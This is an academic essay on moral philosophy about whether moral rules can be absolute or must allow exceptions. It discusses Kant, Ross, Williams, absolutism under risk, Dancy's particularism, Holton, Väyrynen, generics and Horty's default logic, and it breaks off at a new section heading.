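Kant avoided such conflicts by always putting one sort of duty ahead of the other, and his best-known example shows how harmful the results can be. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant complained that a German philosopher forbade lying even to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is hiding in our house. Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

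Kant accepts the example and defends the conclusion in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He considers only a householder who must answer yes or no, so he doesn't forbid silence when it is possible. He also concedes that a lie would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. But he thinks it would wrong humanity in general, because it helps to make people's statements unreliable, and contracts depend on reliable statements. He concludes that truthfulness is an unconditional duty, whatever harm it does.

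Ross explains how this avoids a contradiction. For Kant, duties of "perfect obligation", such as telling the truth and paying debts, admit no exceptions in favour of duties of "imperfect obligation", such as relieving distress. So if only a lie would save the friend, the householder has no duty to save him that way, and the friend dies. Timmermann (2025) reports in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* that interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse".

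Kant also argues that lying could turn out badly. The friend might have slipped out unnoticed, and the lie could then send the murderer away from the house and into his path. Kant says the liar would then be responsible for the death, whereas someone who told the truth would not be responsible for anything that followed. This is one of the weakest parts of the essay, because the friend is much more likely to be where the householder left him, in which case telling the truth would lead the murderer to him.

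Kant replies that the householder does not really harm his friend by telling the truth. The harm happens "by accident", since the householder is not free to choose whether to be truthful. But the householder is able to lie, so Kant can only mean that he is not morally free to, which Constant denies. And a death that the householder foresees when he answers is not an accident in any ordinary sense.

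The argument about contracts is more convincing as an account of law. In *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, Mertens (2016) thinks that Kant's position "cannot be salvaged" but that Kant's essay helps to explain why he considered truthfulness a strict legal duty that the existence of a legal order depends on. A court could hardly function if witnesses lied whenever they expected good to come of it. Yet people who would lie only to murderers are no less trustworthy when they sign a lease. Kant thought that anyone who asks to consider possible exceptions before speaking is already a potential liar. That may be true of someone who looks for exceptions whenever the truth is inconvenient, but it seems a poor description of a man who is hiding his friend.

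### Can people always obey by refraining?

An absolutist who gives up Kant's view of lying can still adopt a similar strategy by saying that only prohibitions are absolute and duties to help never are. A person can obey any number of prohibitions at once by not doing the things they forbid. Someone who is asleep, for example, is not killing, lying or torturing. On this view, the father must refuse to shoot. The gunman will then murder the daughter, but the father won't have broken an absolute duty, because his duty to protect her never included killing an innocent person.

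The same strategy gives an answer in Sophie's case, though a harsh one. If naming a child amounts to handing that child over to be killed, she must refuse, and both children will die. If it doesn't, she may save one of them. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist usually prefer the second answer, that her duty is to save one child or the other. Similarly, hardly anyone says that a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people does wrong whichever one he rescues.

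Promises are harder to deal with. Suppose a man has promised two friends that he will be best man at their weddings, which are on the same afternoon in different cities. "Never break a promise" is worded as a prohibition, but he can't obey it by doing nothing, because he would then break both promises. A duty to do something can be reworded as a duty not to omit it, but doing nothing still violates it.

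The American philosopher Alan Donagan, who believed in absolute rules, thought that such cases need not reveal a flaw in them. If the man knew about the clash when he made the second promise, the rules already forbade him to make it. But this doesn't tell him which wedding to attend. The philosopher Thomas Hill objects that people are often guilty of something, and that morality still requires them to act rightly "from that point on". Donagan's answer also doesn't apply if the man made both promises in good faith and one couple then had to move their wedding. For such cases, Donagan argued that every moral rule contains unstated conditions, so that one of the promises no longer binds. This removes the conflict, but it means that "never break a promise" was not the whole rule.

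A different problem arises when someone has already set a danger in motion. A woman plants a bomb that will kill five people and then repents, but she can disarm it only by killing an innocent night watchman. She breaks the rule against killing if she kills him, but if she doesn't, the bomb will go off and she will have killed the five.

An absolutist can reply that rules govern choices, and the woman has already chosen to plant the bomb. All she can do now is avoid choosing to kill again. A remark in Tarsney (2018), *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, supports this reply. He says deontological theories typically forbid breaking a constraint even to stop oneself from breaking it five times later. On such theories, a person ought not to tell one lie now even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad ones later. If the woman may not kill one person to stop herself from murdering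 five next week, it is hard to see why she may kill one to undo what she did last week.

She can still obey the rule from now on, but she would have to tell five families that she let her own bomb go off because she didn't want to kill anyone.

The reply doesn't work for Foot's tram driver, who is still driving and so breaks "never kill" whichever track he takes. The narrower rule against intentional killing avoids the conflict only by allowing either track, so he needs another principle to explain why he should kill one man rather than five.

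### Ross's solution

On Ross's view, the father's two duties are only prima facie duties, so either can be outweighed. All things considered, he ought to do whichever act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

This blocks the argument at its first two lines. The father has strong reasons to protect his daughter and to spare the stranger, but it doesn't follow that he ought, all things considered, to do each. "Ought" can still imply "can", and the agglomeration principle can still hold for actual duties, because his actual duties won't conflict. If two acts are equally good on balance, his duty is to do one or the other.

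Ross lists prima facie duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, return favours, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve oneself, and avoid injuring anyone. He does not list a duty not to lie, because he derives the wrongness of lying from other duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he held that a lie usually injures the person who hears it, and that it breaks the implicit promise people make, on entering a conversation, to say what they really think.

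In Kant's example of the murderer at the door, these considerations have very little weight against the friend's life. Ross might not even have counted the implicit promise to tell the truth. He thought that if a rich miser poses as a pauper and gets someone to promise him $100, the promise is void because the miser has broken the understanding that both of them would tell the truth. A murderer who claimed to be an old friend paying a visit would have broken the same understanding.

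The father's case is harder. Ross's stricter duty not to injure people is a reason to spare the stranger, and he wrote that in general we may not kill one person to keep another alive. But he thought parents have special duties to their children, and he gave no rule for comparing the two duties. He quoted Aristotle, "the decision rests with perception", and admitted that this perception is highly fallible.

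The American philosopher John Rawls complained that such a theory is "but half a conception". He argued that without reasonable criteria for weighing one principle against another, rational discussion comes to an end. Two people who agree about every prima facie duty might still disagree about what the father should do.

Ross had anticipated the complaint and replied that his rivals had the same problem. G. E. Moore thought that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, but he counted both knowledge and pleasure as good and had no formula for comparing them. Ross also saw no reason to expect that all right acts are right for the same reason. He compared judging an act to judging a poem. A poem may be beautiful in some respects and not in others, and nobody judges its overall beauty by adding up its good lines.

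These replies seem largely right. Rawls avoided some weighing by ranking principles of justice, so that people's basic rights always come before a fairer distribution of goods. But a strict ranking seems to forbid a trivial violation of someone's rights even if it would benefit the worst-off people enormously. People can also reason about a case without a formula. We can ask someone who thinks the father should shoot whether the father should also shoot to save his daughter's leg or a neighbour's child, and they may change their mind when they notice that they can't explain their answers. Still, Ross's theory gives the father no assurance that he has weighed his duties correctly. Ross accepted this, and said that people who act on their considered opinion always take a "moral risk".

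### The regret that remains

Williams thought that even someone who makes the right choice may have something to regret. His example was Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Even if he ought to lead the expedition, it would be monstrous for him to feel that the matter of his daughter was settled. A person who discovers that one of two conflicting beliefs is false can drop it, but duties don't seem to disappear in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* reports his view that rationality requires us to think that conflicts between beliefs, but not ethical conflicts, can ultimately be eliminated.

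Some philosophers use feelings of guilt to argue that real moral dilemmas exist. Nair (2015) summarises the argument in *Moral dilemmas*. It is appropriate to feel guilty only if one ought to have acted differently. In some hard cases, guilt is appropriate whatever one does. So in those cases, one ought to have acted differently whatever one did. The usual example is Jean-Paul Sartre's account of a student who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation.

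But guilt is easy to confuse with regret, which doesn't involve believing that one did wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain she causes, but she knows she was right to operate. Perhaps the student should feel the same way about leaving his mother. Anyone who insists that he ought to feel guilty is assuming that he did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

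People can also understandably feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. In an example from the philosopher Terrance McConnell, a careful driver called Bill kills a seven-year-old boy who sleds under his car. Bill could not have seen him coming. It might be strictly true that Bill has nothing to feel guilty about and owes the parents no apology, but it would be chilling if he said so. His guilt doesn't prove that he faced a dilemma, since he never had a choice to make.

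So regret doesn't establish that people sometimes do wrong whatever they do. It fits better with Ross's view that a duty can be outweighed and still count. Even so, *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason* (Fives 2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. For example, a woman who takes the train because it is faster than the bus doesn't seriously regret missing the cheaper fare.

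Part of the explanation may be that in the moral cases somebody loses something he had a claim to. If the father refuses to shoot, his daughter loses the protection she was entitled to expect from him, and if he shoots, the stranger loses his life. This would also explain why a householder who lies to a murderer has so little to regret, since he has broken a general rule but the murderer had no claim to his help. It would be much more disturbing if the householder told the truth and then called his friend's death an accident.

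### Absolute rules and risk

So far the father and the householder have known whether their acts were of the kind that a rule forbids, but in real life people often don't. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that absolutists have no good way of dealing with this uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three policies for dealing with it.

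An absolutist who forbids any act with the slightest chance of breaking the rule would forbid almost everything. Driving a friend to the airport has a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, and almost any act could break a forgotten promise. If she instead applies the rule only when she is certain that an act would break it, the rule would hardly ever apply, because people are hardly ever certain. The obvious compromise is a limit on risk. For example, the rule could forbid killing someone if the chance that he is innocent is 5 per cent or more, but allow it below that level when enough lives are at stake.

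Jackson and Smith test this with two skiers on different paths down a mountain. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. He may shoot murderers to protect others, but he believes that he must never kill someone who is innocently unaware of the danger. Each skier independently has a 4 per cent chance of being unaware.

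Considered separately, each shot has a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, which is below the limit, so each is permitted. But the chance that both skiers are murderers is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 per cent. If the marksman shoots both, the chance that he kills at least one innocent person is therefore 7.84 per cent, which is over the limit. The rule seems to permit each shot but forbid the pair. This problem is closely related to the agglomeration problem, but here nobody has an impossible duty, since the marksman can easily fire twice.

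He could judge each shot by itself and ignore the total, but then whether he may kill both skiers would depend on how many bullets he uses, and it is very hard to believe that this matters. Killing both with a single bullet would be one act with a 7.84 per cent risk, which is too high, so he would have to use two.

He could instead keep a running total of the risk, so that the first shot uses up most of his allowance and makes the second one wrong. Huemer shows that this works badly for courts, which must never knowingly punish the innocent. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need much stronger evidence in its next case than a new jury would. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was one in 20,000, a million convictions would include about 50 innocent people, so a limit on the legal system's total risk would force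 the courts to close.

The most natural reply is that the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, 2008). Neither skier faces more than a 4 per cent chance of being killed while innocent, and neither can complain about the risk to the other. So the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This also explains why courts may try many people, since no single defendant bears the combined risk of all the trials.

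This is a good answer to the original case, but the problem returns when the risks fall on one person. Suppose an engineer can save two villages from a flood with two explosions, each of which has a 4 per cent chance of killing the same hermit. The engineer may set off either one alone, but together they expose the hermit to a 7.84 per cent risk, and the hermit is entitled to object to that.

Huemer also describes a case in which the individual limit is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the cities faces a risk of more than 10 per cent, so the limit forbids the shot and allows the missile. Defenders could add a rule against acts that are certain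 to kill innocent people. But that rule wouldn't cover a missile with a 1 per cent chance of failing, so they would again need a limit on the total risk, which they were trying to avoid.

Tarsney tries to show that a limit on risk need not be arbitrary. He imagines that he has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. From worst to best, the outcomes are breaking a promise, painting when he had made no promise, enjoying the game when he had made no promise, and keeping a promise. If there is a 50 per cent chance that he promised, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level of this ranking or higher, and more likely for some levels, so he has no good reason to choose the game. At 49 per cent, painting no longer has this advantage, because the game gives him a 51 per cent chance of one of the two best outcomes and painting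 only a 49 per cent chance.

This limit is principled but very lax. As Tarsney acknowledges, a judge should not feel free to punish someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. He presents the limit as the least that rationality requires, so absolutists need a separate justification for anything stricter.

Tarsney answers the problem of the skiers differently. He thinks the marksman makes two choices, one about each skier, even if he carries them out with one bullet. Each choice is within the limit, so he may shoot both. But if the only possible shot would hit both skiers, he has just one choice, and it exceeds the limit. So the marksman may kill both with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, and it is a serious drawback of his way of keeping the rule absolute.

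Someone who gives up absolutism can avoid the problem. Huemer suggests that a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person should count 4 per cent as much as the certainty of killing one, which extends Ross's view to uncertain cases. Suppose the reason against killing one innocent person is as strong as the reason to save 100 lives. The marksman then weighs the equivalent of four lives against the ten he would save with each shot. For both shots together, he weighs eight against twenty, whether he uses one bullet or two. The numbers are invented, as they were for thresholds, but no sensible choice of them would make the number of bullets matter.

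Absolutists can imitate this method by putting an upper limit on the value of saving lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this proposal, which Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach developed, as did D. Black separately. Suppose that saving any number of people is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Then nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person to save any number of others, but it may be permissible to take a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing one.

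This is probably the best version of absolutism under risk, but the upper limit creates a problem. Suppose that saving one large city is worth 90, and that saving a second brings the total to only 99. An 8 per cent risk of killing an innocent person counts 80 against an act, so a pilot is permitted to run that risk to save the first city. He is not then permitted to run the same risk to save the second, because this would add only 9. The people of the second city could fairly ask why their lives count for so much less than those of the people he has already saved.

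## Can the exceptions be listed, and what is left of a rule if they cannot?

People who reject absolute rules can still accept rules with exceptions. Statutes often have pages of exceptions, and someone who thinks killing is usually wrong might hope to treat the commandment against it the same way. If he could list every exception, he would have a universal generalisation that no case could refute.

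### Writing out the whole rule

The rule "killing a person is wrong" needs an exception for self-defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that this exception needs an exception of its own, because people who defend themselves can overreact. Victoria would overreact if she killed Angela to avoid a slap. The rule then becomes "killing a person is wrong, except in self-defence, unless the attacker threatens only a slap". But if Victoria is standing with her back to a cliff and the slap will send her over the edge, killing Angela may be permissible. It isn't permissible if there is a safety net below, unless the net is rotten.

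All of this concerns a single exception. A fuller rule would have to begin something like this. Killing a person is wrong, unless:

- the victim is attacking someone, except when the attack is minor, when a locked door would stop it, or when the victim is himself fighting off a murderer;
- the victim has asked to die, except when he is a healthy young man whose girlfriend left him yesterday;
- the death is a side effect of saving more people, except when the rescuers save them by letting lethal gas into somebody's room;
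- nothing else will save millions of people, except perhaps when the killer created the emergency himself.

In his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Richard Holton sets out an argument that the list of exceptions never ends, which he calls the supersession argument. It applies to any principle on which acts with certain features, described without moral words, are good. We can always think of a further feature that would make such an act bad. If we amend the principle to allow for that feature, we can do the same to the amended principle.

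The word "always" is a prediction, based on how easily philosophers have found exceptions so far. Some of the exceptions are also more alike than they look. The cliff, the net and the rotten net all affect how much harm Victoria faces and whether she has to kill to avoid it. A much shorter rule covers all three: a person may kill in self-defence if the attacker is liable to be killed and the killing is necessary and proportionate.

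But the shorter rule relies on moral words. Calling an attacker liable to be killed means that killing him wouldn't wrong him, and nobody can apply "proportionate" without judging how much harm a threat can justify. "Innocent" is easier to define without moral words, as "not attacking anyone and not guilty of a serious crime", but by that definition the woman stops being innocent when she raises her gun to shoot the man with the knife, and the rule no longer protects her from him. To fix this we would have to write "not attacking anyone *unjustly*", which is another moral judgement.

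A rule with moral words in it can still be useful. If a defender knows that force must be proportionate, she knows to compare the harm she would do with the harm she would prevent, and she knows that the attacker's accent is irrelevant. But she can't work out from the rule alone what she may do.

We could also leave the list unfinished on purpose. Marc Lange's *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* gives an example from the eighteenth-century British navy, in which only aristocrats were commissioned officers, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, there was a fraud, he had shown special gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". Most readers could add another plausible case and would see that "it was a Tuesday" doesn't belong on the list. Perhaps people understand the exceptions to the rule against killing in the same way. But it is fairly easy to see what the naval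 exceptions have in common, while philosophers disagree about what the exceptions to the rule against killing share.

If the list of exceptions is unfinished, the rule is also open to the objection that "killing is wrong, except when it is not" is empty. "Whistling is wrong, except when it is not" is just as true, although no moral rule forbids whistling. So anyone who thinks a rule can hold despite exceptions he can't list should be able to explain why "killing is wrong" is true and "whistling is wrong" is false.

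### Dancy's holism

Jonathan Dancy thinks that we don't need the full rule, because reasons don't work in the regular way that it would require. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends holism, the doctrine that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, "or even a reason on the other side". His clearest example comes from outside ethics. If something looks red to a woman, she normally has a reason to believe that it is red. If she believes that a drug has swapped red and blue in her vision, the fact that it looks red is instead a reason to believe that it is blue, and no longer gives her even an outweighed reason to believe that it is red.

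Dancy argues that moral reasons can change in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if someone wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Wiping the sweat from a person's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it for a torturer at work. Dancy also asks what happens to a promise if the person making it has just promised not to keep his next three promises.

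Holism threatens Ross's view as well as absolutism, since Ross thought that a promise always gives some reason to keep it. A holist can deny even that there is always a pro tanto reason against killing. If a patient begs a doctor for a lethal injection, a holist might say that the fact that it will kill her is a reason to give it. Ross's supporters would answer that only the end of her suffering is a reason to give it, and that the killing is still a reason against it, but not a strong enough one to make it wrong. Both sides could agree that the doctor may give the injection, so the verdict on the case doesn't show which of them is right.

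Dancy allows that some features might always count in the same direction, and he does not conclude that every moral principle is false. But he thinks morality in no way depends on there being such features. He thinks a good judge knows the range of differences a feature can make. He compares this to knowing the word "and", which works differently in "two and two make four" and "John and Mary lifted the boulder". Competent speakers don't derive these uses from one core meaning. Similarly, earlier cases can show a judge what to look for in a new case without determining the answer.

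Generalists reply that we can build the conditions into the principle. If a promise to do something immoral is no reason to do it, the full reason must be "I promised, and it isn't immoral". If promises made under duress don't count either, we can add "and nobody forced me". Dancy objects that these additions are not reasons. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house. The promise counts in favour of helping, while the fact that nobody forced him to make it only enables the promise to count. A complete list of conditions would therefore guarantee that it contained a reason, but Dancy doesn't see why a reason should need that guarantee.

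A principle can respect the distinction between reasons and enabling conditions, which seems right. "A promise is a reason to do what one promised, provided that nobody forced it and the act is not immoral" treats the promise as the reason and the rest as conditions. Holton uses a compost heap to show why holism doesn't rule out such principles. The worms in the heap need a certain level of acidity, so adding something alkaline is good for the heap if it is too acidic and bad if it is already too alkaline. A gardener can still write down a few principles for managing the heap, as long as they mention both the material and the state of the heap. Holton concludes that particularists need a second premise, that infinitely many considerations can matter morally.

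According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy responds to this sort of point by saying that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit the moral facts would be "cosmic accidents". But the gardener's principles are not accidents, because they follow from what worms need. Moral principles would not be accidents either if they followed from something similar.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that right acts must have something in common. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they start from the widely accepted claim that two worlds can't differ morally if they are alike in every other respect. It follows that there is a list, perhaps an endless one, of all the ways an act can be right. People can't learn an endless list, but they can apply the word "right" to new cases. So right acts must share some pattern that people have picked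 up, and a statement of that pattern would be a moral principle.

Dancy replies that people learn the word "bird" from typical birds and then apply it to penguins, which can't fly but are similar enough. This explains well how children learn the word, but all birds do have something in common, their ancestry, whether or not children know it. Holton's comparison with arithmetic serves the particularist better. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all and only the truths of arithmetic, yet nobody thinks arithmetic is arbitrary or impossible to learn.

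Other generalists fall back on principles stated in moral terms. Roger Crisp accepts that lying may not always count against an act, but holds that dishonesty always does. Particularists answer with cases like the platoon leader who is cruel to his soldiers to prepare them for battle. Even if Crisp is right, people need to know which lies are dishonest before they can apply his principle.

A few very specific principles are hard to dispute, such as "it is wrong to kill a little girl merely for fun". Particularists reply that there are too few of these to cover much of morality. This principle is also hard to dispute largely because the word "merely" replaces a long list of exceptions. It excludes any further purpose, such as sparing the girl a painful death or saving many other people.

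### Holton's "That's it"

Holton adds a clause that does similar work to every moral principle. He calls it "That's it", and it means roughly "and that is all that is relevant". An argument against a particular killing then runs as follows:

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

The third line means that no other true principle, together with the facts, supersedes the ones in the argument. A principle supersedes another if it applies under more specific conditions and gives an incompatible verdict. "If something is a killing in self-defence, and that's it, you may do it" supersedes the rule against killing. So when the woman kills the man with the knife, the argument against her fails because its third line is false, though the rule in the second line can still be true.

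Holton's clause solves a problem about logic. Adding a premise to a deductively valid argument can never make it invalid. So if "this is a killing" and the rule against killing were enough to prove that the woman acts wrongly, learning that she is defending herself couldn't affect the proof. With the clause added, the argument is still valid, but if she is defending herself, one of its premises is false. Holton can therefore agree with particularists that no finite set of principles yields every moral verdict, while holding that each true verdict follows from some finite set. He calls this position "principled particularism".

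Holton discusses a worry, which he credits to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, that his "that's it" clause makes every principle true. One example is the absurd principle "if something is a killing, and that's it, you *should* do it". To refute it, we need a wrongful killing to which nothing further is relevant. But for any such killing there is also the principle "if something is a killing, and grass is green, and that's it, you shouldn't do it". This is more specific and gives the opposite verdict, so it supersedes the absurd principle. "That's it" is then false whenever we try to apply the absurd principle, so no case can refute it. The same argument would protect the principle "if something is whistling, and that's it, you shouldn't do it", which seems to be refuted by a man who whistles on an empty beach and does nothing wrong, when nothing else about his act is relevant.

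Holton answers that "grass is green" is an idle clause, and that genuine moral principles contain no idle clauses. This seems right, though he admits that it's not obvious how to work out the details.

A more practical complaint is that his rule gives little help to someone deciding what to do. The woman can't use the argument until she knows whether self-defence is relevant, and the rule against killing doesn't include that information. Holton accepts this. He thinks principles are mainly for justifying moral verdicts, not discovering them. He adds that other theories need a clause like his. A utilitarian can't tell which act is best from a list of pleasures and pains unless she knows the list is complete. But she at least knows what sort of thing might be missing.

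### Hedged principles

Asking why killing is wrong is the obvious way to find out what might be missing. Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* builds exceptions into moral principles in this way. When a feature of an act is a reason against it, something usually explains why, and Väyrynen calls this the "normative basis" of the reason. Lying might be wrong because it damages people's trust in one another, or because the hearer has a right to the truth. Each theory implies its own exceptions. In the board game Diplomacy, which is only fun if the players lie, lying is harmless on the first theory if the distrust doesn't spread beyond the game, and on the second because the players agreed to it.

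A hedged principle about killing would be that an act's being a killing is always a reason against it, provided the act has the property that makes killing a reason against acts. That property explains why the rule holds in ordinary cases, and its absence explains why the exceptions are permissible.

As Väyrynen says, the formula doesn't identify any exceptions until we add a view about what the property is. One of his candidates is that killing deprives the victim of valuable future experiences. On this view, a patient with only agony ahead of her may be an exception, but the man with the knife is not, because he might have had forty good years left. There would still be a reason against killing him, though the woman's reason for defending herself outweighs it. If the property is instead that killing violates the victim's rights, there may be no such reason against killing either of them.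 Väyrynen notes wide agreement that killing in necessary self-defence is a permissible exception, which seems to fit the rights view better.

Once someone fills in the hedged principle, it makes claims that could be false, so it is not empty. The whistling test is harder to pass. Whistling at a funeral is wrong because it is disrespectful, so it seems true that whistling is always a reason against an act, provided that the act has the property that makes whistling a reason against acts. Väyrynen can't reject this principle just because nearly all whistling would be a permissible exception, since he allows that "lying is wrong" could in principle be true even if only a few lies were wrong. He could reply that the real reason against whistling at a funeral is the disrespect, but a critic could then say that the real reason against killing is the loss of a future, or the violation of a right.

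Väyrynen also allows the explanations to have exceptions. If lying is wrong because it undermines people's autonomy, he thinks someone might still deserve to have his autonomy undermined by a lie. There are also "defeaters for defeaters", features that cancel an exception. A promise made under threat usually gives the promiser no reason to keep it, but it may give him one if the threat was meant to stop him from invading another country. So hedged principles don't remove the need for a list of exceptions, although a good theory of the basis would explain why each exception is on the list.

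### Privileged conditions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little's account separates killing from whistling better. They compare moral rules to claims like "fish eggs turn into fish", which is true even though most fish eggs are eaten or poisoned first. Tsu (2009) explains in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie* that Lance and Little take such claims to describe what happens in "privileged conditions". Lying is wrong in privileged conditions, and they could presumably say the same about killing. Self-defence is then a departure from the privileged case, just as being eaten is for a fish egg. The man whistling on the beach is the privileged case for whistling, and the funeral is the departure, so "whistling is wrong" is false.

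This fits the way people ask for explanations. If a woman kills a man, we want to know what could have made it permissible, but nobody asks what made it permissible to whistle on the beach. Dancy has similarly suggested that some features are reasons by default, so that we need a special explanation only when they fail to count. Particularists need a distinction of this kind because they allow almost any feature to be a reason in some context, and without it killing would seem no more important than whistling. But McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, object that most ways of drawing the distinction are either implausible or no help to particularists.

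Tsu argues that "privileged conditions" can mean two things, neither of which helps Lance and Little. The phrase might mean the conditions that reveal a thing's nature. Biologists can take fish eggs out of a river, away from predators and pollution, and see what they turn into, but nobody can separate a lie from the liar, her motive, the person she lies to and the consequences. Tsu doubts that anything would be left to examine. Alternatively, the privileged conditions for lying might be the conditions in which lying is wrong. "Lying is wrong in privileged conditions" is then trivially true, as is "whistling is wrong in privileged conditions".

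Lance and Little think that people can recognise privileged conditions through their practical grasp of a concept. Someone who understands matches doesn't strike them under water. Tsu replies that this skill doesn't show which conditions are privileged. People from a watery Atlantis who move to the Australian outback could regard water as the privileged condition and dry land as the exception, and they would still light just as many matches.

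Tsu sets too strict a standard for removing the context. Fish eggs can't develop without water and oxygen, so biologists isolate them only from whatever interferes with them. Likewise, a killing requires a killer and a victim, but there are far too many killings in which the victim didn't attack anyone, ask to die or endanger anyone.

His point about Atlantis is more serious. Someone could treat self-defence as the privileged case and murder as the departure from it. To show what is wrong with this, we need a theory of what makes killing wrong that explains why an attack removes or outweighs the existing objection to killing. Väyrynen's normative basis could provide this explanation. The idea of a privileged case could in turn help Väyrynen exclude the rule against whistling.

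### Moral rules as generics

Some of Lance and Little's best examples, such as "tigers have stripes", are generics, which generalise without using "all" or "some". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ravi Thakral argues that moral principles are generics. Some generics have far more exceptions than others. "Mosquitoes have wings" has hardly any, but "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true even though very few do. Thakral suggests that "stealing is wrong" similarly has more exceptions than "pleasure is good". A principle against torturing babies just for fun may have none, like the rule that bishops in chess move diagonally.

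This is a plausible account of what people mean. Someone who says that killing is wrong doesn't usually feel refuted by a case of self-defence, just as nobody gives up "ducks lay eggs" after meeting a drake. But "whistling is wrong" sounds false even to someone who remembers the funeral example, so generics seem to pass the test. It is hard to say why, and philosophers and linguists still disagree about what makes generics true. Frequency doesn't explain it, because "books are paperbacks" sounds false even though most books are. The comparison is a good reason to think that a rule can hold despite its exceptions, but it doesn't explain why the rule against killing does.

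If moral principles are generics, they may also be weaker guides than people suppose. Ducks lay eggs and Donald is a duck, but it doesn't follow that Donald lays eggs. Similarly, "killing is wrong" and "this is a killing" may not be enough to show that this killing is wrong. We would also need to know roughly how common the exceptions are, or whether this killing is likely to be one.

### An example in default logic

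In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the philosopher John Horty gives a more exact account of what people can conclude from rules with exceptions. He uses default logic, in which new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one. A default is a rule for drawing a conclusion from a fact unless something interferes. A stronger default may support the opposite conclusion, or a further fact may exclude the default so that it no longer supports anything, which philosophers call "undercutting".

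Suppose we find out about a killing one fact at a time, and reason with these four defaults:

1. If an act is a killing, conclude that it is wrong.
2. If the killer had to do it to save her own life from an attacker, conclude that it is permissible. (This default is stronger than the first.)
3. If the killer started the fight by trying to murder the other person, exclude default 2.
4. If the killer had clearly surrendered before she had to defend herself, exclude default 3.

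The table shows what we should conclude as each new fact comes in.

| New fact | Effect on the defaults | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth killed Tom. | Only default 1 applies. | Wrong |
| Tom was attacking her with an axe, and she had no other way to survive. | Defaults 1 and 2 conflict, and 2 is stronger. | Permissible |
| She had broken into his house and tried to murder him. | Default 3 excludes 2, so nothing opposes 1. | Wrong |
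| She had dropped her weapon and surrendered before he picked up the axe. | Default 4 excludes 3, so 2 applies again and defeats 1. | Permissible |

The conclusion changes three times without anyone adding an exception to the first default. A fifth default could cover the case of the slap, and the other four would stay as they are.

The example also shows two ways in which a reason can fail to decide a case. When we learn about the axe, default 1 still applies but a stronger default overrides it, so the fact that Ruth killed someone still counts against what she did, as Ross would have said. When we learn about the break-in, default 2 stops applying, so Ruth's need to save her life does nothing to justify the killing. Dancy's holism describes this sort of change, yet here it results from four general rules. Horty applies his theory to Dancy's argument, and the example suggests that holism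 alone is no reason to give up principles.

Default logic is closer than Holton's method to the way people usually reason. On Holton's account, we have to assume that nothing else is relevant before we can conclude that Ruth acted wrongly. In default logic, we may draw that conclusion as long as we don't know of anything that interferes with it, and withdraw it if we learn of something that does. But this means we will sometimes condemn people because we don't yet know the facts.

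The defaults do have content. If we replaced "killing" with "whistling" in the first one, we would have to conclude that the man on the beach was doing wrong. But the logic doesn't determine which defaults to accept or how to rank them. Horty lets people reason about the ranking with further defaults, but someone still has to decide which of those to accept. We ranked necessary defence above the rule against killing because we already believed that Ruth may defend herself. If the supersession argument is right, no finite list of defaults will be complete.

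### The Golden Rule

The literal Golden Rule does less well on these accounts. We could start a list of exceptions, such as when other people have different tastes, live in a small flat, or hate pain that the agent enjoys, but the agent's own wants don't seem to explain why the rule gives the right answer when it does. A host who loves broccoli has a reason to serve it to guests who love it too, because they will enjoy it, and he would have the same reason if he hated it. In Väyrynen's terms, the basis of the reason is the guests' enjoyment, so a hedged version of the rule wouldn't need to mention what the host would like.

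The host can still use his own taste as a default. "If I would like this, conclude that my guest would like it" is sensible when he knows nothing else about her, but it no longer applies once he learns that she hates broccoli. This default is about what other people want, so he needs a separate moral principle to decide what he should do, whereas "Killing is wrong" can itself be a moral default. Gensler's version of the Golden Rule only requires consistency and may have no exceptions to list, so it doesn't need defaults or hedges.

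## How do people treat the maxims when they meet an exception?

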